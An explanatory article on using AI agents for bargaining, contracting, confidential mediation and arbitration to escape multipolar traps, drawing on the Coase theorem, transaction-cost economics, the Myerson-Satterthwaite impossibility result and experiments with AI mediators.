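# AI-enabled bargaining, contracting and arbitration as coordination technology

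## Multipolar traps, transaction costs and the Coase theorem

AI-enabled bargaining, contracting and arbitration refers to a family of proposals for using artificial intelligence to help people, companies and governments reach agreements and keep them. In a typical version, software negotiates for each party, a program holds the money at stake and releases it once each side has done its part, and an automated arbitrator (a third party whose decision both sides have agreed in advance to accept) settles any dispute. Besides making paperwork cheaper, some supporters hope these tools will end harmful races in which every competitor would prefer a shared limit but would fall behind by adopting one alone.

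How reasonable that hope is depends on why such limits are missing. Economists studied this question long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### A race that nobody wants

In a multipolar trap, competing parties each do what is best for themselves, and all end up worse off than they would under a shared limit. In an arms race, for example, two countries spend heavily on weapons, neither gains an advantage, and both would be richer with smaller arsenals.

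In the smallest version, two firms are developing the same risky product. Each can take the time to be careful, or race. The table gives Firm A's payoff first and Firm B's second.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing earns A 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, which makes racing a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both firms understand the payoffs. Promising each other to be careful wouldn't help much, because a firm that fully believes its rival's promise still earns more by racing.

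Now suppose the firms sign an agreement under which a racer pays a fine, F, and somebody can collect it. Racing then earns 4 − F against a careful rival and 1 − F against a racing one, while care still earns 3 and 0. If F is above 1, care is the dominant choice. The fine only has to exceed the gain from racing, which is small here compared with what the firms stand to lose. But if inspectors catch only one racer in four, the fine has to exceed 4 for the average penalty to stay above 1, and that is more than a successful racer earns.

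Firms can sometimes avoid racing without a fine. If they expect to meet again, each can threaten to race in every later round once the other has raced. Racing then gains a firm 1 now but loses it 2 in every later round, and with these payoffs the threat is enough if the chance of another round is at least one in three. The threat does not work if one round could settle the race for good or if neither firm can see what the other did. Goodwill is another way out, and Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post written against pessimism about such traps, suggests that it may take little more than assuming people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. That would not be enough in this game, where a firm would have to value each unit of its rival's payoff at a third of its own before care became the better choice.

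Racing raises a firm's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other firm's by 3, whatever the other firm does. Economists call such a loss an externality, which is a harm or benefit from an action that falls on someone who had no say in it. The argument for AI bargaining borrows heavily from the standard theory of externalities, which is about pollution.

### The factory and the laundry

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) begins with a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists of the time followed Arthur Pigou and recommended making the owner pay for the damage, taxing the smoke, or keeping factories out of residential districts. Coase objected that this treats the harm as running in only one direction. Stopping the smoke would also harm the factory's owner, and Coase argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

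*The Problem of Externality* (Dahlman, 1979) uses the example of a laundry next door to a source of smoke. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoke ruins $100 worth of linen a year and a filter that stops it costs $60 a year. Fitting the filter then saves a net $40 a year.

If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory owner buys the filter for $60, because the laundry's permission to emit smoke would cost at least $100.

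If the law gives the factory a right to smoke, the laundry owner stands to lose $100 and would pay up to that amount to prevent the smoke. The factory owner would fit the filter for anything above $60. These limits are the parties' reservation prices, the worst price each would accept, and any payment between them leaves both better off. They might settle on $80.

| | Laundry holds the right | Factory holds the right |
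|---|---|---|
| Does the factory fit the filter? | Yes | Yes |
| Payment from laundry to factory | $0 | $80 |
| Factory's position | −$60 | +$20 |
| Laundry's position | $0 | −$80 |
| Both together | −$60 | −$60 |

The air is equally clean in both columns, and only the payments differ. But bargaining does not always produce clean air. If the filter cost $150, the factory would keep smoking under either rule. A laundry owner with the right to clean air would sell it for between $100 and $150, and one without that right would not offer enough to pay for the filter.

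Coase illustrated this with a cattle-raiser whose herd tramples a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the raiser is liable for damage, keeping the steer means paying the farmer $3, and if not, it means forgoing the up to $3 the farmer would have paid to have it removed. Either way the third steer costs the raiser $3, and the herd ends up the same size.

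Bargaining can also lead to remedies that a compensation rule alone would miss. In another of Coase's examples, the farmer makes a profit of $2 a year from land where the cattle do $3 of damage. The cattle raiser, who must pay for that damage, would pay the farmer anything under $3 to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2.

### What the theorem requires

George Stigler named the result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) finds dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and separates two claims within them. The efficiency claim is that if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach the arrangement with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start. The stronger invariance claim is that they will reach the same arrangement whoever holds the rights at the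 start.

Both claims require clear rights and bargaining without transaction costs. The laundry owner cannot sell permission to emit smoke, or know whether to pay for a filter, until the law settles who has the right to the air. Coase stated both conditions explicitly, along with an assumption that the farmer and the cattle raiser sell their goods in competitive markets.

Later arguments made it clearer that agreements must also be binding. The economists Aivazian and Callen, in an example that Medema reproduces, imagined two polluters, A and B, and a victim, C. Alone, A earns $3,000 and B earns $8,000. The best outcome for the three together is worth $40,000, and C can reach it by paying A and B to shut down. But A and B could earn $15,000 as a pair, so A offers B a little more than C did, and C then outbids A. No division of the $40,000 is stable, because the three possible pairs could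 earn $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000 on their own, and it would take $41,000 to leave every pair content. If negotiation is free and nothing binds, the parties can keep rearranging the deal forever. Coase's answer was that they would sign contracts with penalty clauses. How common the problem is remains open to argument. One later analysis that Medema cites found that bargaining still succeeds in five cases out of six if all payoffs are equally likely, and that it can fail only where the polluters gain by joining forces. Still, the example is a difficulty for the view that low transaction costs are enough by themselves.

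### What it costs to make a deal

Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". To make a deal, people have to find out whom to deal with, tell them they want to deal, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that the other side is keeping to it. Dahlman sorted these transaction costs into three groups: search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement.

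Transaction costs change the laundry example considerably. The deal over the filter is worth $40 to the two owners together, but suppose that meetings, lawyers and inspections would cost $50. If the factory holds the right to smoke, the laundry owner now puts up with the smoke and loses $100 a year. If the laundry holds the right, the factory owner fits the filter, because no deal is needed. The law's initial allocation of rights now determines whether the air is clean, whereas without transaction costs it determined only who paid. This was closer to Coase's real subject. By Medema's count, the famous bargaining result takes up 14 of the article's 44 pages, and Coase meant it mainly as a useful fiction.

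If the cost of bargaining falls from $50 to $5, the owners make the deal after all. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance as work that AI agents could do at very low cost.

Dahlman adds a caution that applies to new technology as much as to governments. As long as a deal costs $50 to make and is worth $40, the two owners can do no better than leave the smoke alone. Calling the smoke a failure requires showing that some other arrangement would remove it for less, with that arrangement's own costs included.

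### Who gains

The theorem does not address fairness. In the example, moving the right from the laundry to the factory makes the laundry owner $80 a year poorer and the factory owner $80 richer, without changing the air quality. People who expect to bargain therefore have good reason to fight over who holds the right at the start.

In practice, who holds the right at the start also affects what the parties agree. Suppose the smoke affects not a laundry but a family who would accept no less than $100 a year to live with it, and who can spare only $40. If they have a right to clean air, they get the filter. Otherwise they cannot cover its $60 cost, and they breathe smoke. A laundry short of cash could borrow against the linen the filter would save, but the family's comfort and health bring in no income to borrow against. People also tend to ask more for giving up something they own than they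 would pay to acquire it (the endowment effect), which is another reason rights stay where the law first puts them. Coase thought that effects of wealth would normally be small enough to ignore. Medema replies that a theorem needs more than what is normally true, and in the version he defends, the outcome is independent of who first holds the right only under tight restrictions on people's preferences and means. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which builds its case for AI agents on Coase, accepts the point and treats the first allocation of rights as a constitutional choice.

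### Three ways to lose a good deal

Sometimes the parties never find the deal. The laundry owner may not know that filters exist, or which of several chimneys is causing the damage. Easier communication and search directly address this problem, and it seems safe to expect AI to help a lot with both.

Sometimes the two sides find a worthwhile deal but cannot agree how to split the gain. Suppose there is $40 to share and each side wants most of it. The factory owner says that the filter costs $95, and the laundry owner says that the smoke does only $70 of damage. If both stick to their stories, no price suits them both, and they lose a deal that would have benefited each of them. Coase did not worry much about this and expected people to divide a gain reasonably. The legal economist Robert Cooter was more pessimistic and proposed a "Hobbes theorem", in which the parties never agree on the shares.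 The economist Jack Hirshleifer set Coase's theorem beside a "Machiavelli's Theorem", in which nobody passes up a chance to gain by exploiting someone else, and called the two partial truths. That sounds right, but Medema, who reports this debate, concludes that this kind of private information is fatal to the logic of the Coase theorem. Faster offers may help people find a compromise, but they do not make anyone honest about a reservation price, and free communication makes threats as easy to send as proposals. When a deal needs the consent of many neighbours instead of one, some can also refuse in order to be paid more, or let the others pay.

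Sometimes the parties agree on terms but cannot trust each other to keep them, which economists call a commitment problem. For example, the laundry owner might pay for the year in advance, and the factory owner might then switch the filter off at night. The two-firm race is almost purely a commitment problem. Each firm knows who its rival is, the terms are obvious, and an even split gives each firm 3. The deal fails only because each firm would gain by breaking it.

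Dahlman argues that all transaction costs, including enforcement costs, come down to a lack of information, since people with enough foresight could write protection into the contract or refuse to deal with a cheat. This argument fits the laundry better than the race, because a firm that refuses to deal with an untrustworthy rival must still compete with it. Machines that gather and process information cheaply are therefore only a partial remedy for the race. Cheap monitoring raises the odds of catching a racer, and so lowers the fine needed to deter one. But someone must still be able to make the racer pay, and states have no court above them that can do this.

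## The case for AI bargaining, contracting and arbitration

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, written in a personal capacity. Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent built on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can). The agent learns its owner's preferences in detail and bargains with other people's agents all day, mostly about everyday nuisances such as noise, traffic and diesel fumes.

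### A price for every street

Suppose a delivery truck is about to turn into a street where a child has asthma. Today the council either bans trucks or lets them all through. In Krier's example, the family's agent posts a high price for letting diesel vehicles in, the neighbours' agents add their own, and the truck's agent compares the total with the cost of going round. With invented numbers, if the total is $3 and the detour costs $2, the truck goes round. If the detour costs $5, the truck's owner pays the $3 and saves $2 compared with a ban. When a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to nothing. To make sure people pay, Krier suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a program holds the money.

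Nobody would call a meeting over $3, so the street gets one crude rule for every truck on every day. Krier's example also assumes that the residents, not the truckers, initially hold the right.

In another example, a developer wants to put up a building that the neighbours find ugly. The developer's agent finds the price at which every homeowner would consent, instead of lobbying the planning authority. If fifty homeowners want $4,000 each and the site is worth $300,000 to the developer, the building goes up and the homeowners share $200,000. If the site is worth only $150,000, the developer doesn't build. When everyone must consent, any homeowner has a reason to hold out for a fortune, so Krier proposes a club through which the neighbours make one joint offer.

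Krier would settle some community matters by a vote in which rich and poor count equally, rather than by price. Krier's example is neighbourhood character, the same thing the developer is buying from the homeowners. Agents would switch between the two methods depending on the issue, but somebody has to decide which method applies to which issue, and that decision looks a lot like ordinary politics.

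Easier negotiation could also help large, badly organised groups. Today, most residents would never hear of a local factory's plan to increase its emissions. Krier imagines the AI agents of 10,000 residents responding to such a plan by joining forces at once and naming a single price.

These arrangements still need a government. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. Krier calls the state a "framework guarantor", which defines property, enforces contracts and punishes crime, while agents do most of the balancing of competing interests. The state must also forbid some things outright, because someone who means to release a pathogen is not trying to bargain, and Krier accepts that nobody can put a price on a risk to civilisation.

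### Negotiators, arbitrators and inspectors

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* is closer to a set of engineering plans. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and describes tools that people could start building with today's AI systems.

In Forethought's design for negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that bargains for its principal, the person or organisation it represents. The delegate reads the background documents, asks its principal about anything unclear and chooses a strategy. The delegates communicate through a mediator, a neutral system that can help them find a deal but cannot impose one. The mediator receives confidential information from both sides, searches for terms that both would like, and reveals only its proposal. Forethought concedes that lying to the mediator will sometimes help a side under any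 design that finds most of the good deals, and aims for one in which lying seldom helps much.

The contract names an AI arbitrator for any disputes. When the parties sign, they check that the system has interpreted the terms correctly. If a dispute arises, it collects documents and transaction records, interviews each side and gives a reasoned decision, which an escrow program can carry out immediately. An unhappy party can pay a small fee for a more thorough second review or a larger one for a human review, and can ultimately go to court. Forethought argues that the risk of an expensive dispute deters people from making deals. If so, cheap arbitration would help even the many parties who never use it.

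Confidential monitoring bears most directly on races. Two rival companies might both be willing to limit a dangerous line of research but unwilling to open their files to each other. Under Forethought's scheme, they would hire an AI auditor and give it an agreed list of questions. The auditor would examine all the files and report its answers to both companies, along with how confident it is that nobody hid or doctored anything. Its operators would then delete the data. In the two-firm race, an auditor that caught nearly every racer, instead of one in four, would cut the fine needed to deter racing from more than 4 to little more than 1.

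Forethought thinks monitoring of this quality is among the hardest of its tools to build. It also wrote that nobody yet had security good enough for high-stakes negotiation, or a way to verify fully that an AI arbitrator is neutral. It expects businesses to adopt these tools before diplomats do, so the tools would be applied to arms races late.

Forethought supports only the "defense-favoured" versions of these tools that the title refers to. The same tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup, so it wants people to choose carefully which versions they build. It argues for building some because somebody will do it anyway, and because without better coordination AI companies will probably race ahead as fast as they can.

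Public money is already going into the field. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), reuses Krier's truck example and notes that nobody will draft a contract over two pence of pollution. ARIA has put nearly £50m into the programme, which funds open-source tools, basic research and an "Arena" where agents compete for prizes. Some agents there try to complete a task without breaking a security policy, such as a rule against leaking data, while others try to make them break it.

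ARIA's most distinctive idea is that software can make promises that people cannot. One agent can let another read its code and simulate how it will behave. A lender's agent could examine a borrower's financial history and then prove that it had kept no copy. ARIA wants agents to make contracts like these "without intermediaries", whereas Krier's truck fee ultimately depends on a court. Some of this difference is in terminology, since ARIA counts a security protocol as a contract. But when a promise concerns money or machinery outside the program's control, someone still has to make the company pay the fine, even with proof that it broke the promise.

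### An earlier fall in costs

The economists Shahidi and colleagues ask how AI agents would change ordinary digital markets, leaving superintelligence aside. They expect some clear gains for buyers. An agent can compare every option, ignore advertising that carries no information, and choose the phone contract that fits how its owner uses the phone. It can also bargain for longer than a person would, because it uses computing power rather than a person's time. In their example, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

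They also note that most price differences between sellers survived the move to online shopping, though many economists had expected them to disappear once anyone could compare prices in seconds. Some sellers made their prices harder to compare. Where products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find the product that suits them best and become less willing to switch. Sellers who face shoppers' agents will have good reason to find new ways of hiding prices. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that only evidence can settle whether agents make people better off overall. The same caution seems to apply to bargaining about shared limits, where the parties will also adapt as deals become easier to make.

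### The long-run hope

Krier expects people to use agents first for office thermostats and parking disputes, come to trust them, and perhaps one day use them in disputes between states. The largest hope for these tools concerns who wins in the long run. In the two-firm race, a careful firm earns nothing against a racing rival. If contests like this decide who grows, careful and kind parties will gradually lose out. Protecting them then seems to require suppressing competition itself. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what this might involve, including enforced limits on growth, technology and military power, and finds it frightening.

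Binding deals that are easy to make offer firms a way to avoid this race. A careful firm could promise to stay careful if its rival does the same, and both would earn 3. The ruthless firm need not become kinder to accept, because it too prefers 3 to the 1 it gets when both race. The firms could then keep competing, but without the kinds of competition that leave them all worse off.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) takes the idea furthest. It suggests that superintelligent AI might make contracts "iron-clad" and negotiation almost effortless, so groups with very different values could trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups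 that want the same resources for incompatible purposes have much less to trade. Threats are another worry, since someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort concessions from someone who does.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Multipolar traps persist mainly because agreements are costly to make and keep.
2. AI cuts those costs greatly.
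3. The parties then reach the good deals that are available.
4. The deals hold.
5. Whoever runs the tools does not bend them to their own advantage.
6. The gains exceed what harmful coalitions gain from the same tools.

If all six premises are true, AI bargaining would end many harmful races and leave the world better off. But a premise may not hold for every trap. All six might hold for street fumes and only two or three for an arms race, so we would learn little about the arms race from success with the fumes.

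The claim that AI cuts costs is safer for some costs than for others. Searching and drafting are already getting cheaper. The economics blog Knowledge Problem points out that, as this happens, the difficulty moves to telling the agent what one wants and checking what it did. Other costs exist because somebody profits from them. Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that large platforms could keep customers' switching costs high by restricting which outside agents the platforms' own agents may communicate with.

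### Are costly agreements the main reason?

The first premise, that traps persist mainly because agreements are costly, is most convincing where many people each have a little at stake, as on the street with the truck. Even there, cost is not the only obstacle. Cameras that read number plates already make it cheap to charge vehicles for entering an area, and London does so, but most cities do not. A reader replying to Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site objected that much of this pricing is possible today "and humans *hate* it". Some deals may not happen because people dislike having a price on such things, and a cheaper negotiator would not change that.

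The premise is weaker for races among a few powerful parties. Their lawyers' fees are trivial compared with the stakes, but like the two firms, they have no way to bind themselves. A defender of the premise can answer, following Dahlman, that enforcement is a transaction cost too. That rescues the premise but makes it true almost by definition, since any missing deal now counts as proof that some transaction cost was too high. The argument then depends on the second premise, which has to mean that AI makes enforcement easy even between parties with no court above them.

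Krier discusses a version of this problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu raised about rulers. A ruler cannot credibly promise not to abuse power in the future, because nobody can enforce a contract against the ruler. Krier replies that public records of prices and deals, together with automated audits, would make breaking such a promise more politically damaging. That might be true where voters or rival politicians can punish the ruler, but elsewhere the audits would only document the breach.

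Some rivals may also not want the deal. Carlsmith distinguishes races that every party regrets, which coordination could fix, from contests in which one side's values give it an edge. The extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and so has no wish to slow down. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. In milder, more familiar cases, one side will lie when the other won't, or doesn't consider whether its strategy causes suffering.

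Changing Firm B's payoff in the two-firm race shows how much this matters. Firm A earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race, so it would pay up to 2 for a binding deal. Suppose Firm B enjoys racing for its own sake and values a race between them at 4 instead of 1. It will give up the race for a payment of at least 1 on top of the 3 it earns from mutual care, so a deal is still possible. If B values the race at 6, it needs at least 3, which is more than A will pay, so the deal fails even with no transaction costs. When A does pay, its other rivals also have a reason to seem reckless, so that A will pay them too.

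Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of the races that all sides regret, but thinks the best futures would still require substantial limits on competition. If that is right, making deals easier to reach reduces but does not eliminate the need to suppress competition.

### When a cost carries information

Easier communication can also make some deals harder to find. Another reader of Krier's essay objected that certain transaction costs are useful, because someone who bears them reveals something about what they want or can do. For example, when a good job application letter took an evening to write, sending one showed some interest in that particular job. Suppose an employer used to receive 50 letters, 20 of them from people who really wanted the post. Once AI can write a letter in seconds, 1,000 arrive. The same 20 people are among the applicants, but everyone now looks keen, so the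 employer can't easily pick them out.

Shahidi and colleagues treat this congestion as an externality. Each applicant gains a little by applying more widely, but employers then have more applications to read and a harder time picking the right person. If all the applicants do this, none of them stands out, and cheap AI may have created a small multipolar trap in which they are all worse off than if they had agreed to send fewer applications.

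People usually reply that AI makes screening easier too, since an AI interviewer can talk to all 1,000 applicants. The reader who raised the objection had tried an AI interviewer and was impressed. Shahidi and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which job seekers interviewed by AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by a human.

That answers about half of the objection. An interview can measure skill, probably better than a letter does, but it is less good at showing who would take the job, because an applicant's agent can effortlessly profess enthusiasm for every employer. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect platforms to reintroduce some costs on purpose, for instance by charging for each post on a social network. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already lets their owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. A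 fee is less wasteful than an evening of letter-writing because someone receives the money, but it also shuts out keen applicants who are poor. A cap on applications avoids that, because people who can send only ten a month will choose them carefully, whatever their income.

Krier's instant coalitions have a similar weakness. A resident who sits through a planning meeting about a factory clearly minds about it. But when 10,000 agents object within a second, some of them for people who have never heard of the factory, the number of objections is little evidence of how much anyone minds. The factory's owner has to judge that from the price the residents ask, which they have a strong incentive to inflate.

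## Mediators and the limits set by private information

If a factory owner claims that a $60 filter costs $95, and a laundry owner claims that $100 of damage is only $70, they can miss a deal that would benefit both. Neither wants to be the first to tell the truth, because if the factory owner admits that any payment above $60 is enough, the laundry owner will offer $61.

Each owner can tell a mediator their real figure in private, and the mediator can suggest $80 without revealing either figure. An AI delegate would try to get its own side a better price, and an arbitrator could order the factory to fit the filter for $80. Either owner can turn down a mediator's proposal, so hiring a mediator is much less risky than hiring an arbitrator.

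### A confidential mediator, step by step

Human mediators often meet each side separately, and an AI mediator would start the same way. It would ask each owner what the smoke or the filter really costs, and about anything a price leaves out, such as whether the factory could burn its dirtiest fuel on days when the laundry is closed. It would then search for terms that leave both owners better off than no deal. It can try far more combinations of terms than a person would have the patience for.

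Next, the system would put one proposal to both owners. Each would answer privately, and the deal would take effect only if both said yes. Otherwise they would learn only that there was no deal. Finally, the system would delete the interviews.

Even this procedure reveals some private information. A proposal of $80 suggests to the factory owner that the smoke does at least $80 of damage, which is useful to know if the talks fail and start again later. A bare "deal possible" or "no deal" reveals less, but an owner who could keep submitting different false figures would soon work out the other side's limit. The mediator therefore has to restrict how often each side can submit figures.

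A promise to delete the interviews gives little protection if whoever runs the server can copy them first. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides a running program even from the machine's operator, can address this. It would have to keep outsiders from reading the interviews or altering the program, let both owners check that the program running is the one they inspected, and stop any copy from reaching a log or a backup. Another option is secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute a result together without any of them holding both secrets. It suits a narrow question, such as whether the laundry's highest price exceeds the factory's lowest, better than a long conversation with a language model.

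These methods protect secrets, but they do not make the mediator fair or give anyone a reason to tell it the truth. A biased model runs just as securely as a neutral one, and the mediator's owner may have a reason to prefer the biased one.

### Why honesty doesn't pay

Suppose the security is perfect and the mediator splits the difference between the two figures the owners report. It proposes $80 if both are honest, but $95 if the factory owner says that the filter costs $90 and the laundry owner is honest. The lie earns the factory owner another $15 and is risky only if the laundry owner is lying too.

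Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that a cleverer mediator cannot fully solve this problem. They consider a seller with one object and a single buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but sees the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Both care only about their average gain. If they take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no outside money, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the deal is worthwhile and only then.

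This result covers every way of bargaining, including ones nobody has invented yet, because of an argument called the revelation principle. A mediator could replace any form of haggling, however many rounds of offers it involves, by asking both people for their true figures, working out how each would have haggled, and announcing the result. Neither would gain by lying to this mediator, because it already bluffs for them as well as they could themselves. So if any procedure completed every worthwhile trade, one with honest reports would too. Proving that no procedure with honest reports can do so rules out all the others. Forethought has impossibility results of this kind in mind when it concedes that people will sometimes gain by misleading its mediator.

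### The standard example

Suppose the seller's cost, c, and the buyer's value, v, are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c, which happens half the time.

A buyer values a good at 0.80 and faces an honest seller whose cost, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A mediator sets the price halfway between the buyer's reported value, r, and the seller's reported cost. Trade happens whenever c is below r, so the buyer's average gain is 0.8r − 0.75r². The buyer gains 0.16 by honestly reporting 0.80, but 0.21 by reporting 0.53, because the lower price on the remaining trades more than offsets the loss of the others.

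The seller reasons the same way, so both shade their figures. In an equilibrium that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with cost c names a price of 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v names 2v/3 + 1/12. The buyer's price reaches the seller's only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.80 names 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.60 names 0.65, so they lose a trade worth 0.20.

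Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure does better on average. A square with sides of length 1 shows how much trade is lost. Each point in the square is a possible pair of cost and value, and the worthwhile trades fill a triangle with an area of 1/2. Those where value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 fill a smaller triangle whose two equal sides are 3/4 long, so its area is ½ × (3/4)², or 9/32. Trade therefore happens in about 28% of cases instead of 50%.

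The lost trades are the least valuable ones, so the share of value lost is smaller than the share of trades lost. A gap of size d has a probability density of 1 − d. If every worthwhile trade happens, the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Counting only gaps of at least 1/4 gives 9/64, which is 27/32 of the maximum, or about 84%.

| Rule | Smallest gap at which they trade | Share of all pairs that trade | Share of possible gains |
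|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade happens | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Best feasible rule | 1/4 | 9/32 | 27/32 |
| Broker who maximises profit | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The last row is for a broker who controls the only channel between the buyer and the seller and keeps the difference between what one pays and the other receives. This broker earns the most by blocking three-quarters of the worthwhile trades.

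A mediator can get honest answers by applying the best feasible rule itself. It promises a price of (v + c + ½)/3 if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4, and no deal otherwise. Neither side then gains by lying. But to keep that promise, the mediator must sometimes refuse to propose a deal even when both sides' honest reports show that they would benefit from one. A system trained to find as many deals as possible would propose these deals anyway, which would give later buyers and sellers a reason to exaggerate.

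This limit does not depend on how long bargaining takes or what it costs, so an AI mediator that tried a million offers a second would still capture at most 27/32 of the gains.

This limit rules out a perfect outcome, but 84% would still be a large improvement for people who currently make no deals. AI could also reduce the loss by making each side's costs easier to estimate, because the gap that blocks a trade is a quarter of the range of uncertainty and shrinks with it. The problem disappears if the ranges don't overlap. If everyone knows that a filter costs at most $70 and the smoke does at least $80 of damage, a fixed price of $75 always works. The two-firm race is similar. Both firms know that both prefer mutual care, so hidden reservation prices don't explain why they race. Real AI developers discussing a pause may know much less about each other.

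### What would remove the loss

An outside subsidy would allow every worthwhile trade to happen. Suppose that whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost, the mediator pays the seller that value and charges the buyer only that cost. Neither party's report affects their own price, so neither gains by lying. The subsidy covers the difference, which averages 1/6 per pair. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that this is the smallest subsidy that works in this example, and it equals the entire expected gain from trade. A buyer and seller can also defraud the mediator by agreeing to report 1 and 0 and sharing the payment.

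Competition also reduces the loss. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, a paper on when the theorem fails, lists several proofs that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A seller who exaggerates in a crowded market loses the customer to someone else. This is encouraging for phone contracts but not for the laundry, which has only one factory next door. When many people must all consent to the same decision, as with Krier's 10,000 residents, larger numbers make the problem worse.

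Sharing the right at the start is a less obvious remedy. If each person in the standard example owns half of the object, both can report their values, and the one who reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of the value they reported. Each does best by reporting honestly, because neither knows whether they will buy or sell, and the temptations to overstate and understate cancel out. The object always goes to the person who values it more. So with private information, who holds the right at the start can determine both who pays and whether the parties reach the best outcome.

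The theorem also assumes that people can always misrepresent their private information. Sometimes they can't, because the other side can ask for proof. The factory owner could show the mediator a quote for the filter, and the laundry owner could show the accounts. This works less well for a family who simply hate the smoke, since no document records how much they mind.

Proving one fact can also reveal others that a party needs to keep secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war over some territory. One has a strong army and could get a better offer by letting inspectors confirm it, but the inspectors would also discover the weak point in its defences. It refuses inspection, its rival offers too little, and they fight. In the paper's solution, each side submits a program that can read the other's. A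 program discloses its side's secrets only if the other program is committed to the agreed settlement. Otherwise, it withholds them and punishes the other side.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain fully efficient outcomes without a mediator. The same programs can also sustain many worse outcomes, so the parties still have to settle on a good one. The larger difficulty is that conditional disclosure solves the problem of private information only if the commitment problem has already been solved, because the programs must actually control what the countries do.

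### Finding words that everyone accepts

The best-known experiment with an AI mediator was about political opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) introduced the "Habermas Machine". Over several experiments, 5,734 people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

People typically worked in groups of five, and each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those rankings in a simulated election to choose among them. The members then ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to revise it. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

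Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by having one member of each of 75 groups mediate, with a bonus for every winning statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result provides little evidence of how the machine compares with a good professional.

The discussions also moved people closer together. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points as opinion shifted towards one side. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views received a weight of 29% in the first statements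 and 36% in the revised ones.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. It also reports a wider worry that approval is a poor measure if people can't trace or contest how a system has represented them. *Habermolt* (2026) focuses more on effort. Participants in these systems still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so Habermolt uses AI representatives to do that work.

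The more important limitation for bargaining is that people give up nothing by endorsing a statement. Members of these groups didn't have to pay for the policies they approved and had no reservation prices to hide. The factory owner and the laundry owner could both endorse a paragraph about sharing the cost of clean air fairly and still be $25 apart on how much each should pay.

### Mediating when something is at stake

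Later experiments used disputes with more issues to settle. In Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people played a seller arguing with a buyer, played by an AI model, over a basketball jersey. They had to settle a refund, two bad reviews and an apology. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, against 7% for untrained human mediators, and the sellers' messages became less angry and upset after it stepped in. But someone walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The mediators could see both sides' stated preferences, so nobody had to decide whether to confide in them.

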